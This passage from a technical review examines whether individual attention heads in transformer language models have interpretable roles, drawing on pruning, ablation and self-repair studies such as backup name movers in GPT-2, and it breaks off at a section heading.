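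The paper describes the adapted measure as more practical, since developers don't usually train models to work with a head missing. Its drawback is that retraining can change the surviving heads so much that they no longer correspond one to one with the originals.

This explanation is a conjecture based on earlier studies. Those studies also differed in their models, tasks and definitions of an interpretable head, so the difference in pruning methods may not be the whole explanation. A direct test would apply both methods to the same model and sort the surviving heads by the same criteria.

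### The same task with different attention patterns

The second step of the argument is to treat a head's attention pattern as evidence of its role. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* tests this on a task simple enough to analyse mathematically, predicting brackets in a Dyck language. Sequences in this language contain several types of bracket, which must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. In a bounded Dyck language, the nesting also has a maximum depth.

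To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unclosed bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket, and the role of such a head would be easy to describe.

But the model can also solve the task by cancelling out the matched brackets. Consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $v$ be what the brackets so far contribute to the second layer's attention output, and let $u$ be the contribution of one extra matched pair. Inserting $\beta$ such pairs earlier in the sequence doesn't change which bracket should close next. After layer normalisation, which rescales the result to length 1, the output is

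$$\frac{v+\beta u}{\lVert v+\beta u\rVert}$$

If $u$ isn't zero, this expression approaches $u/\lVert u\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and the information in $v$ about which bracket is still open disappears. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $u = 0$, which means the two brackets in each matched pair cancel out. The paper proves that this balance is necessary under mild conditions, and that it is also sufficient if the other parts are constructed suitably.

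Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that attends equally to every position. Suppose each opening bracket has a value vector $b$ that depends on its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket has $-b$. In the sequence "[()", the round brackets cancel, and only the vector for "[" remains. The head's output identifies the open bracket, but its attention pattern would be the same for any sequence of that length. In an experiment, models with attention fixed as uniform were more than 99 percent accurate.

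Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the readable solution either. The paper trained small two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all of them were at least 97 percent accurate. It then summed the squared differences between the models' attention patterns on the same sequence. The average was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on how the models represented position, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. With a fixed first layer that represented only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so strong constraints on the rest of the model can make the patterns much more consistent.

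A readable attention pattern can also be misleading. A single-layer model learned to copy its input with over 90 percent accuracy, while its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Attending to brackets doesn't help with copying. The model could copy without attention, because the residual stream already carries each token forward at its own position.

These are toy models with one head per layer, so we can't use them to estimate how often attention patterns are misleading in large language models. But they show that a head can be essential to the task without having a recognisable pattern, and that a recognisable pattern may be unrelated to the task.

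### Heads that attend to the first token

One might naturally assume that the heads removed by pruning were doing nothing. In current language models, many of them put most of their attention on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that over 70 percent of heads do this.

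*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head can attend to it and add very little to the residual stream. For example, suppose a head puts 95 percent of its attention on a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 5 percent on a name with a value vector of length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the name contributes one of length 0.5, so most of the head's output comes from the name even though it receives only 5 percent of the attention.

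Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and too much blending would make the positions hard to tell apart. A head can attend to the first token to leave the residual stream almost unchanged when it has no useful information to add.

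A head can also do this for some inputs and not others. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which whether zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B changed the model's loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A study that used only Wikipedia might prune a head that matters for code.

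Some sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with near-zero values from "broadcast" sinks, whose values are as large as those of ordinary tokens. In a small model trained to spread information from one token to all the others, the heads attended heavily to that token because the task required its content. The two kinds of sink can look alike in a plot of attention weights.

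Sok and colleagues pruned the heads that attend most to the first token, and the effect varied widely between tests. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent, with no retraining, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9 to 64.3 percent. On the GSM8K maths problems, which require written-out answers, its accuracy fell from 86.1 to 31.7 percent. Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K accuracy fell much less, from 71.5 to 66.7 percent.

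The removed heads therefore looked redundant on multiple-choice tests but not on long calculations, at least in Qwen3-4B. This may be because a slight loss of quality at each word rarely changes which answer the model picks, but has many chances to cause a mistake during a long calculation.

The amount of attention a head gives to a sink is also an unreliable guide to the head's importance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed single heads from models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing some heads improved performance and removing others reduced it, even when the heads had similar sink scores.

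Excluding sink heads may also make important heads look more interpretable than they are. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating them changed the probability of the right answer. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attended mainly to the first token. The study excluded these to focus on heads with interpretable behaviour. That is reasonable for studying interpretable heads, but the remaining heads aren't evidence that important heads usually have readable patterns.

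### Heads with a fixed attention pattern

Other heads attend in almost the same way whatever the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such heads need to compute their attention. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, they picked the 36 heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts and replaced each pattern with a fixed average that depended only on position. The heads kept their value and output matrices, which continued to train, so what they added to the residual stream still depended on the words.

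By the end of training, perplexity was only 0.77 percent higher than in an ordinary model, and replacing half of the heads raised it by 2.49 percent. In a billion-parameter model, the increases were 0.51 and 2.03 percent, though Li and colleagues trained that model with a single random seed.

The result depended on giving the rest of the model time to adapt. Replacing a quarter of the heads at the end of training raised perplexity by 8.17 percent, more than ten times as much as doing so at the midpoint.

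These heads spread their attention widely. They gave the first token only 0.023 percent of it on average, so they were not attention sinks. The 64 most recent tokens received 19 percent of their attention, compared with 41 percent for other heads in the same layers. A head that averages over a long stretch of text could supply information about the text's subject or style, although Li and colleagues didn't test what these heads contribute. Such a head's attention would look equally spread out on a recipe and a legal contract, but its output could be quite different.

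In a separate set of runs with three seeds, Li and colleagues compared fixing the patterns of the 36 steadiest heads with removing those heads entirely. Fixing the patterns raised perplexity by 0.66 percent, and removing the heads raised it by 0.81 percent. Judging by perplexity alone, the model hardly needed these heads. Fixing the patterns of 36 random heads, with the same number in each layer, raised perplexity by about 1.28 percent, which is more than removing the steadiest heads did.

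The difference was larger in a memory test. Li and colleagues took models in which they had replaced or removed a quarter of the heads later in training, and trained them to recall the value paired with a given key. Every model learned to do this almost perfectly with eight pairs. With 64 pairs in a text of the same length, the model with fixed patterns was 54.4 percent accurate, while the pruned models were 26 to 29 percent accurate. Removing the heads had raised perplexity by only about 0.25 percent compared with fixing their patterns.

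The ordinary model also scored below 30 percent with all its heads intact, so the advantage came from both fixing the patterns and keeping the heads. The pruned models did better when the texts got longer but the number of pairs stayed at eight. Still, heads that seemed almost worthless for predicting ordinary text could make a large difference to recall.

A head that Michel and colleagues call "redundant given the rest of the model" may still have a function. It may be removable because it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, because other parts of the model can replace what it adds, or because the test rarely requires it. To show that a head has no function, researchers would have to measure its output as well as its attention on every kind of text the model is meant to handle.

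## Which heads have been tied to particular meanings?

Most roles that researchers have assigned to heads in pruned models concern position, grammar or rare words. Evidence about meaning comes mainly from studies in which researchers choose a function in advance, such as linking a pronoun to the person it refers to, and search a model for heads that perform it. In the stronger studies, they then remove or alter those heads to see whether the model performs the function less well.

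### Coreference in BERT

Clark and colleagues found an early example, a coreference head in BERT's fifth layer. On CoNLL-2012, a collection of annotated texts, the head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for word matching.

The head did slightly better than word matching on names (73 percent against 67) and much better on descriptions such as "the company" (58 percent against 40). Word matching can't connect "the company" with an earlier "the firm", so Clark and colleagues suggest that the head may recognise synonyms, which would be a semantic ability.

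But they scored the head only at words that had an earlier mention, in texts cut to 128 tokens, so the score doesn't show what the head does at other words. Without an ablation, the score shows only a correlation.

Early studies also used different criteria for each role and usually reported averages. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced these with one score and a statistical test. For each role they list the tokens that a head with that role should attend to, which they call a sieve. A head's score at one position is its average attention to the tokens in the sieve, divided by its average attention to all tokens. Because attention weights add up to 1, this simplifies to

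$$\beta = \frac{|I|}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\alpha_s$$

where $|I|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $|S|$ is the number in the sieve and $\alpha_s$ is the weight on token $s$. If a head gives 20 percent of its attention to a sieve of 5 tokens in a text of 100, the score is 4. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

Pande and colleagues assigned a role to a head only if they could reject, at p < 0.05, the hypothesis that its mean score was 3 or less. They used 1,000 texts from each of four tasks. The test matters because scores vary a lot between texts, and a few extreme scores can lift the average above 3.

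The study tested four roles, none of them semantic: attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related tokens, to tokens in the same sentence, and to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. On average, 71 percent of the heads that passed the grammar test also passed the test for nearby tokens, so even a statistically secure grammatical label may reflect position as much as grammar. The same method could test for coreference by measuring attention to earlier mentions, but it would still show only a correlation.

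### Heads that copy

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences such as "Aunt Sally", probably have the best-understood role of any kind of head. But that role is copying, which works as well for a string of digits as for a name and has little to do with meaning.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests this role by adding attention patterns instead of removing heads. It uses five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training, with ten random starting points for each size. In one task, the model is given a series of digits, then most of the same series again, and has to supply the next digit. Models learned to do this abruptly, at different points in training.

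The study took the first saved copy of a model that could do the task and the last one that couldn't. It inserted attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one, one head at a time, and picked the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right digit. Inserting all 16 patterns together recovered most of the later copy's ability. These heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

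This is close to the top of the scale because the account of how induction works predicts which patterns a model must have, and supplying those patterns produces the ability. But the ability belongs to a group of heads working together, and inserting more of them increased the gain.

Retrieval heads also copy, but over long distances. Patel and colleagues found them with a method from Wu and colleagues. They hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that the sentence answers. In one needle, the best thing to do in Beijing is to walk in Chaoyang Park and have an espresso in the evening. As the model answers, a head gets credit each time its largest attention weight is on the needle token that the model is writing. The head's score is the number of such tokens divided by the length of the needle.

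A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.01, a low bar that it can meet by pointing to the right token for one in a hundred needle tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, 203 of 784 heads passed in at least one of five languages, and 117 of those passed in all five. Patel and colleagues averaged scores across 600 examples per language, but these combine 20 text lengths and 10 positions with only three needle sentences, so the ranking could partly reflect those sentences.

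### Retrieval across languages

Patel and colleagues then changed the task so that copying wasn't enough. The text and the needle are in English, and the model has to answer in another language, such as German. A head gets credit when its largest attention weight falls on an English token that matches the German token being written in meaning. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. To find such heads for English answers, they wrote the needle in Chinese.

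The evidence for a semantic function is stronger for these heads than for retrieval heads, because a German word and its English equivalent often share no letters. Another language model supplied the token links used to identify the heads. Compared with human annotations of English–Chinese pairs, 67 percent of its links were correct, and it found 89 percent of the links that people had marked. Links from a different aligner identified largely the same heads.

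In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads were mostly different. For English, German and Swahili, only 2 of the 15 highest-scoring heads were on both lists. The strongest retrieval-transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, and the strongest retrieval heads were mainly in the last few layers.

Patel and colleagues masked the top 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on single-language tasks, which need no translation. The table shows average accuracy on maths word problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili.

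| Masked heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 24.7 |
| 25 random heads | 52.0 | 23.3 |
| 25 retrieval heads | 38.9 | 19.7 |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Without the retrieval-transition heads, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the English problems alone fell from 73.2 to 3.6 percent. The heads clearly matter, but this doesn't show that they matter for translating concepts into words. Patel and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models reason independently of language and that these heads turn the results into words of any language. A simpler explanation is that the model can't write coherent text without them.

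Their own error analysis fits the simpler explanation at least as well. It covered German exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when intact and incorrectly after either kind of masking. Nonsense, repetition or loops made up 64 percent of the failures with retrieval-transition heads masked, compared with 13 percent with retrieval heads masked. A language model sorted the failures, and it agreed with a human on 78 percent of a sample of 50. The masking, as they describe it, also makes a head add an even average of the text instead of nothing, which could itself disrupt the model's writing.

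The evidence therefore shows only an intervention effect. To show a task-specific effect, Patel and colleagues would need a task that the model still does well without these heads. There are some hints of such a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking retrieval heads did more harm than masking retrieval-transition heads on Chinese exam questions and on finding answers in German passages.

### Heads that carry a task

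To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information. They averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts for the same task. They then ran prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer revealed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. This raised the probability of the right answer much more for some heads than for others.

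The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. When Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream in a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task anyway. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that removing these heads hurt models' ability to learn from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

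Adding and removing the heads' output gives stronger evidence than removing it alone. The heads' function is also related to meaning, since the vector distinguishes "give the opposite" from "give the capital city". But the heads indicate which task to do, and other parts of the model must still find the answer. The same heads also contribute to many different tasks, so none of them is specific to opposites.

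### Reading a head's output as a list of words

The methods so far start from attention patterns or changes in the model's answers. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) instead examine which words a head's output resembles. At the end of a language model, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token. Each row of the matrix is a vector for one token, and adding that vector to the stream generally raises the token's score. If a head's outputs consist mostly of the vectors for "July", "October" and "December", the head probably helps the model produce the names of months.

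Basile and colleagues collect a head's outputs on $n$ texts, averaged over the tokens in each text, and stack them into a matrix $H$ with one row per text. They then look for a small set of token vectors that can rebuild all the rows, using an algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with the residual $R = H$, the part of the outputs still to be explained.
2. For each token vector $D_j$, add up the sizes of its inner products with the rows of $R$, and select the token with the largest total.
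3. Find the combination of all the tokens selected so far that best fits $H$, by least squares.
4. Subtract this fit from $H$ to get a new $R$, and return to step 2.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|D_j \cdot R_i\right|, \qquad W = \arg\min_W \lVert H - W D_S \rVert_F$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens selected so far, $D_S$ contains their vectors and $W$ holds the amount of each token in each text. The subscript $F$ means that the error is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences.

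Suppose each vector has two numbers, "red" is (1, 0) and "seven" is (0, 1). A head's outputs on three texts are (3, 0.2), (−2, 0.1) and (4, −0.1). Ignoring signs, the total for "red" is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 and the total for "seven" is 0.4, so the algorithm selects "red". This token accounts for more than 99 percent of the summed squares of the outputs. The second text adds to the total even though the head lowers the score of "red" there, so the method finds heads that raise or lower the scores of certain words.

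An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a single vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Basile and colleagues note that this is one step of their algorithm on one text. Using many texts and several steps gives cleaner lists. They ran Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on trivia questions. For one head in layer 25, their method listed "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The logit lens, combined over the same kind of questions, gave "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February" for that head. Other heads produced lists of nationalities or numbers. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how many heads have lists this clean.

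To find heads for a particular attribute, Basile and colleagues keep only the token vectors for words from a list, such as the names of countries, and run the algorithm again, typically for 50 steps. They rank heads by the fraction of the variance in their outputs that these words explain. The ranking needs no training or gradients, but it can detect only outputs that line up with words in the vocabulary. A head that passes information to later heads in some other form would rank low, even if it were important.

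### Flipping and amplifying the chosen heads

Basile and colleagues tested the rankings by multiplying the outputs of the top heads by −1 or by 5. Multiplying by −1 is harsher than ablation. If a head adds a vector $v$ to the stream, zeroing it removes $v$, while flipping it removes $2v$ and lowers the scores of words that the head normally raises. The results show that the heads can control certain words, but overstate how much removing the heads would hurt the model.

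For comparison, they flipped ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads per layer as the chosen set but no heads in common with it. They also flipped the heads that ranked highest under the logit lens.

Flipping the top eight country heads in Mistral-7B noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other trivia questions fell more gradually as more heads were flipped, and flipping random heads had little effect. Flipping the heads chosen by the logit lens hurt both kinds of question equally, which is evidence that country questions are not simply easier to disrupt.

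Basile and colleagues also had LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines a language model with an image encoder, write captions for photographs. The table gives the results for 16 heads, as percentages of the unaltered model's values. CIDEr measures caption quality by comparing the captions with ones that people wrote. The random figures are medians.

| Kind of word | Frequency, chosen heads × −1 | Frequency, random heads × −1 | Quality, chosen heads × −1 | Frequency, chosen heads × 5 | Frequency, random heads × 5 |
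|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18 | 115 | 91 | 139 | 102 |
| Sentiments | 10 | 132 | 98 | 497 | 88 |
| Quantities | 10 | 103 | 83 | 150 | 96 |

Flipping the colour heads removed "pink" from a caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater. Amplifying the sentiment heads changed a caption about a girl with a smile to one about "a happy girl" with "a big smile". Removing one kind of word while keeping most of the caption intact is good evidence of a task-specific effect, and the evidence is stronger because the effect can be pushed in both directions.

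It is less clear that these heads represent meaning. When Basile and colleagues amplified the quantity heads, a caption about two women walking dogs became one about three people walking two dogs. The new caption had more number words but the wrong number of people. Those heads seem to make the model mention numbers more without helping it count. Word lists can also pick out the wrong heads. Basile and colleagues had to leave out sentiment words that Gemma3-12B splits into several tokens, because the method otherwise selected heads for producing single letters.

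The same method reduced toxic language. Flipping 32 heads in Mistral-7B cut the number of toxic responses to 66 percent of the original on one set of prompts and 49 percent on another. Flipping random heads instead resulted in 113 and 95 percent. Toxic words that were not used to choose the heads also became rarer, so the heads affect a broader category than the list used to find them.

In image classification, comparisons with random heads gave clearer evidence of specialized heads in LLaVA than in other models. Flipping LLaVA's top 32 heads for handwritten digits reduced its accuracy on digits to 12 percent of the usual level, while flipping random sets of heads left it at 99 percent. In Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have fewer heads, flipping 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to about 40 percent of the usual level, which makes it hard to separate a specific effect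 from general damage.

Heads chosen for one set of images also affected related sets. When Basile and colleagues flipped heads chosen for digits, LLaVA's accuracy on traffic signs dropped, presumably because many signs have numbers on them. This supports the idea that the heads respond to numbers rather than to a particular dataset.

### Content and abstraction

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, sorted heads by a broader distinction. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. Turning around doesn't change the answer, and replacing the painting with a mountain shouldn't either, but people and models both did better with distant landmarks than with nearby objects.

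Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six variants of each problem to find the heads involved. Three change a relation that should matter, such as "north" to "south", and three change content that shouldn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the model on the original problem, replaced one head's output with that head's output on a variant, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. A head is abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation has a large effect, and content-sensitive if changing the content does.

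They then zeroed increasing numbers of the top heads of each kind and measured how well the model's pattern of right and wrong answers still matched people's. In Gemma-4-12B, zeroing content-sensitive heads weakened the match much more than zeroing the same number of random heads. Zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than zeroing random ones. The difference between content-sensitive and random heads also held across 15 models and in a second set of problems where only the irrelevant content varied.

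Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns in the content. However, the researchers drew the heads for their random control from all the remaining heads, without matching layers. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers. All later layers depend on the earlier ones, so removing heads there may do more damage whatever their role. The researchers also used only five random draws for each number of heads.

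Removing content-sensitive heads lowered the models' accuracy more than removing random heads did, so it affected accuracy as well as the models' resemblance to people. This evidence shows the effect of removing a group of heads together. "Content" is also a very broad label. It covers paintings, mountains, soup and lamps, and a head could count as content-sensitive by responding to almost any change of noun.

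### Describing heads as programs

A program describes a head more precisely than a label like "content-sensitive". Hayes and colleagues generated programs that can replace the attention patterns of many heads. They gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories. The model wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern, then revised it once after seeing the function's best and worst predictions. The functions could use standard tools for parsing grammar. Producing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

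The program that best fit a head had been written for a different head 96 percent of the time in GPT-2 and almost always in TinyLlama. Choosing each head's program from the whole collection raised the average overlap between predicted and real patterns by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama. (The paper gives two averages for GPT-2's best programs, 69 percent in the main text and 61 percent in an appendix.) A program that fits many heads describes behaviour they share and doesn't identify what is distinctive about any one of them.

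Few of the well-fitting programs describe anything semantic. Many of GPT-2's heads, especially in the early layers, match programs that attend mainly to the first token, and grammatical programs are more common in the middle layers. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are simple. Semantic heads could still be common, but a program that links pronouns to people is much harder to write than one that points to the first token, so the programs would probably fit semantic heads badly.

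Replacing 30 to 40 percent of the heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But in GPT-2, deleting the same heads preserved accuracy about as well until roughly half of them were gone. For those heads, a program may accurately describe attention that the questions don't require.

### Double dissociation

Many of these studies show that removing some heads hurts a task more than removing random ones. Research on brain injuries offers a stricter test of specificity. If damage to one area impairs speech but not face recognition, speech might simply be more fragile. Finding that damage to another area impairs face recognition but not speech rules out that explanation. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

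For heads, the test requires two tasks and a set of heads for each. Removing each set should harm its own task and spare the other. Huang's comparison of copying with addition tested only half of this, because the heads were chosen using only the copying task.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, ran the full test on seven models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained each model on two tasks at once and ranked its heads for each task with Michel and colleagues' gradient score. They then removed the top 30 percent for one task or the other, which is about 43 of the 144 heads in the base version of BERT. If $P_A$ is the intact model's performance on task A, and $P_A(\setminus H)$ is its performance without the set of heads $H$, the dissociation score for task A is

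$$D_A = \frac{P_A(\setminus H_B) - P_A(\setminus H_A)}{P_A}$$

A task's score is positive if removing its own heads hurts performance on that task more than removing the other task's heads does. Li and colleagues count a double dissociation when both tasks have positive scores, and call it distinct when the two scores average at least 10 percent.

One pair of tasks for BERT was sorting news stories by topic and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

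| Heads removed | Topic accuracy | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Top 30% for topics | 85.9 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% for questions | 92.4 | 53.0 |

The scores are 6.9 percent for topics and 13.3 percent for questions, an average of 10.1, which counts as a distinct double dissociation under the paper's criterion. Yet removing the topic heads lowered topic accuracy by 8 points and question accuracy by 26. The criterion requires only that each task depend more on its own heads than on the other task's heads, which is much weaker than the usual meaning of a double dissociation.

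By this criterion, Li and colleagues found double dissociations for all ten pairs of tasks in every model they fully fine-tuned. In BERT's base version, four of the ten pairs were distinct. The average score across pairs was 13.4 percent in RoBERTa and 10.9 percent in DeBERTaV3.

They also trained BERT on all five tasks together. Removing 30 percent of the heads at random lowered the score on each task by 1 to 5 points. Removing the heads ranked highest for sentiment lowered accuracy by 10 points on film reviews and 14 on MultiNLI, so the top-ranked heads were clearly more important than average. But calling them "sentiment heads" would be misleading, because they matter for MultiNLI too.

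Similar tasks had lower dissociation scores, as one would expect if they rely on the same heads. The scores seem to depend more on the content of the tasks than on whether the input is one sentence or two. When Li and colleagues turned the news task into one about whether two sentences share a topic, its average dissociation score with the question task rose only from 10.1 to 10.6 percent.

Some of the specialisation arises during fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues froze BERT's pretrained weights and trained only the output layers, the average score across the ten pairs was 6.3 percentage points lower. They also increased specialisation by updating only each task's top-ranked heads in the attention layers near the end of training. This improved average performance on a standard set of language tasks by 0.76 points across five models, whereas choosing the heads at random helped much less.

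A double dissociation between two sets of 43 heads doesn't show that any single head is specialised. The same is true of most of the successful attempts to tie heads to meanings, which involve 25 retrieval-transition heads or 8 to 32 heads from Head Pursuit. One or two heads in a set might produce most of the effect, as seems to happen with maths in Llama-3.1-8B, or no head might have a noticeable effect alone. Researchers can distinguish these cases by altering the heads one at a time and in smaller combinations, with the same controls they used for the whole set.

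## Does a head's role depend on which other heads are present?

Removing several heads together can have a large effect even when removing any one of them has little. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small language model with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads each. It was trained on children's stories mixed with passages that contain a secret code, then other text, then a request for the code. Xu chose four first-layer heads whose outputs became much more varied as the model learned to answer. The table shows the effect of zeroing them.

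| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy at recalling the code |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 | 0.129 |

The four separate drops add up to 0.366, but removing the heads together causes a drop of 0.692. Anyone testing one head at a time would probably dismiss head 3. Yet when the model has to produce the code, all four heads give the place where the code first appeared 42 to 95 times as much attention as a typical position. The group is also fairly specific, since removing it raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82, only slightly more than removing the four control heads, which raised it to 1.80.

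### Why the effects don't add up

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the damage from removing each of two heads, and $D_{12}$ the damage from removing both. The interaction between the heads is

$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts interactions between heads into three kinds of logic gate. Two heads that back each other up form an OR gate, which has a positive interaction. In an AND gate, the model needs both heads, so removing either one does all the damage and removing the second adds nothing. In an ADDER gate, each head contributes separately and the interaction is zero.

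The usual experiment corrupts one component of an intact model, which misses OR gates. The opposite experiment restores one component of a corrupted run. This finds OR gates but misses AND gates, because restoring only one input to an AND gate doesn't restore its output.

The accuracy pattern that makes Xu's four heads look like an OR gate can also arise when the heads' contributions simply add up. Suppose each head adds 1 to the score of the right code, and the best wrong code scores 2.5. The right code wins 4 to 2.5 with all four heads and 3 to 2.5 with three, but loses with none. Removing one head doesn't change accuracy, even though every head contributes the same amount. To rule this out, researchers need a continuous measure, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

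### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of heads that replace each other. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the difference between the two names' logits, which are their scores before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. On average, the logit for "Mary" was 3.56 higher.

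Three heads near the end of the model, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. These heads copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues fed them a name directly, it was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Yet removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, when it should have ruined the model's answers. Other heads had begun to write the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers, two copied both names equally, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

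*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on its own prompts. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Because the logit difference is continuous, the simple threshold effect that might explain Xu's table can't explain this result.

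Backups also make it hard to know when a list of heads is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly and still miss half of the mechanism. They test for this by removing the same heads from the proposed circuit and the full model, then checking that the two still perform alike. Their own 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

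### How common is self-repair?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer contributing more, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction but lowered it less after the ablation.

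Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested several families of models on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. They compared the change in the right word's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

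$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Layer normalisation causes part of this repair, without any help from backup heads. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the scale goes up by 2 percent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the measured drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers,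 though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They examined one head closely on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing its output caused this kind of rescaling on all of those tokens, and substituting its output from another text caused it on 91 percent of them.

Rushing and Nanda also found that whether the backup name movers act only as backups depends on the prompts. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names even when no other head has been removed. They also do so on Wang and colleagues' sentences if they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads usually respond first. However, they report informally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

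### Did the backups switch on?

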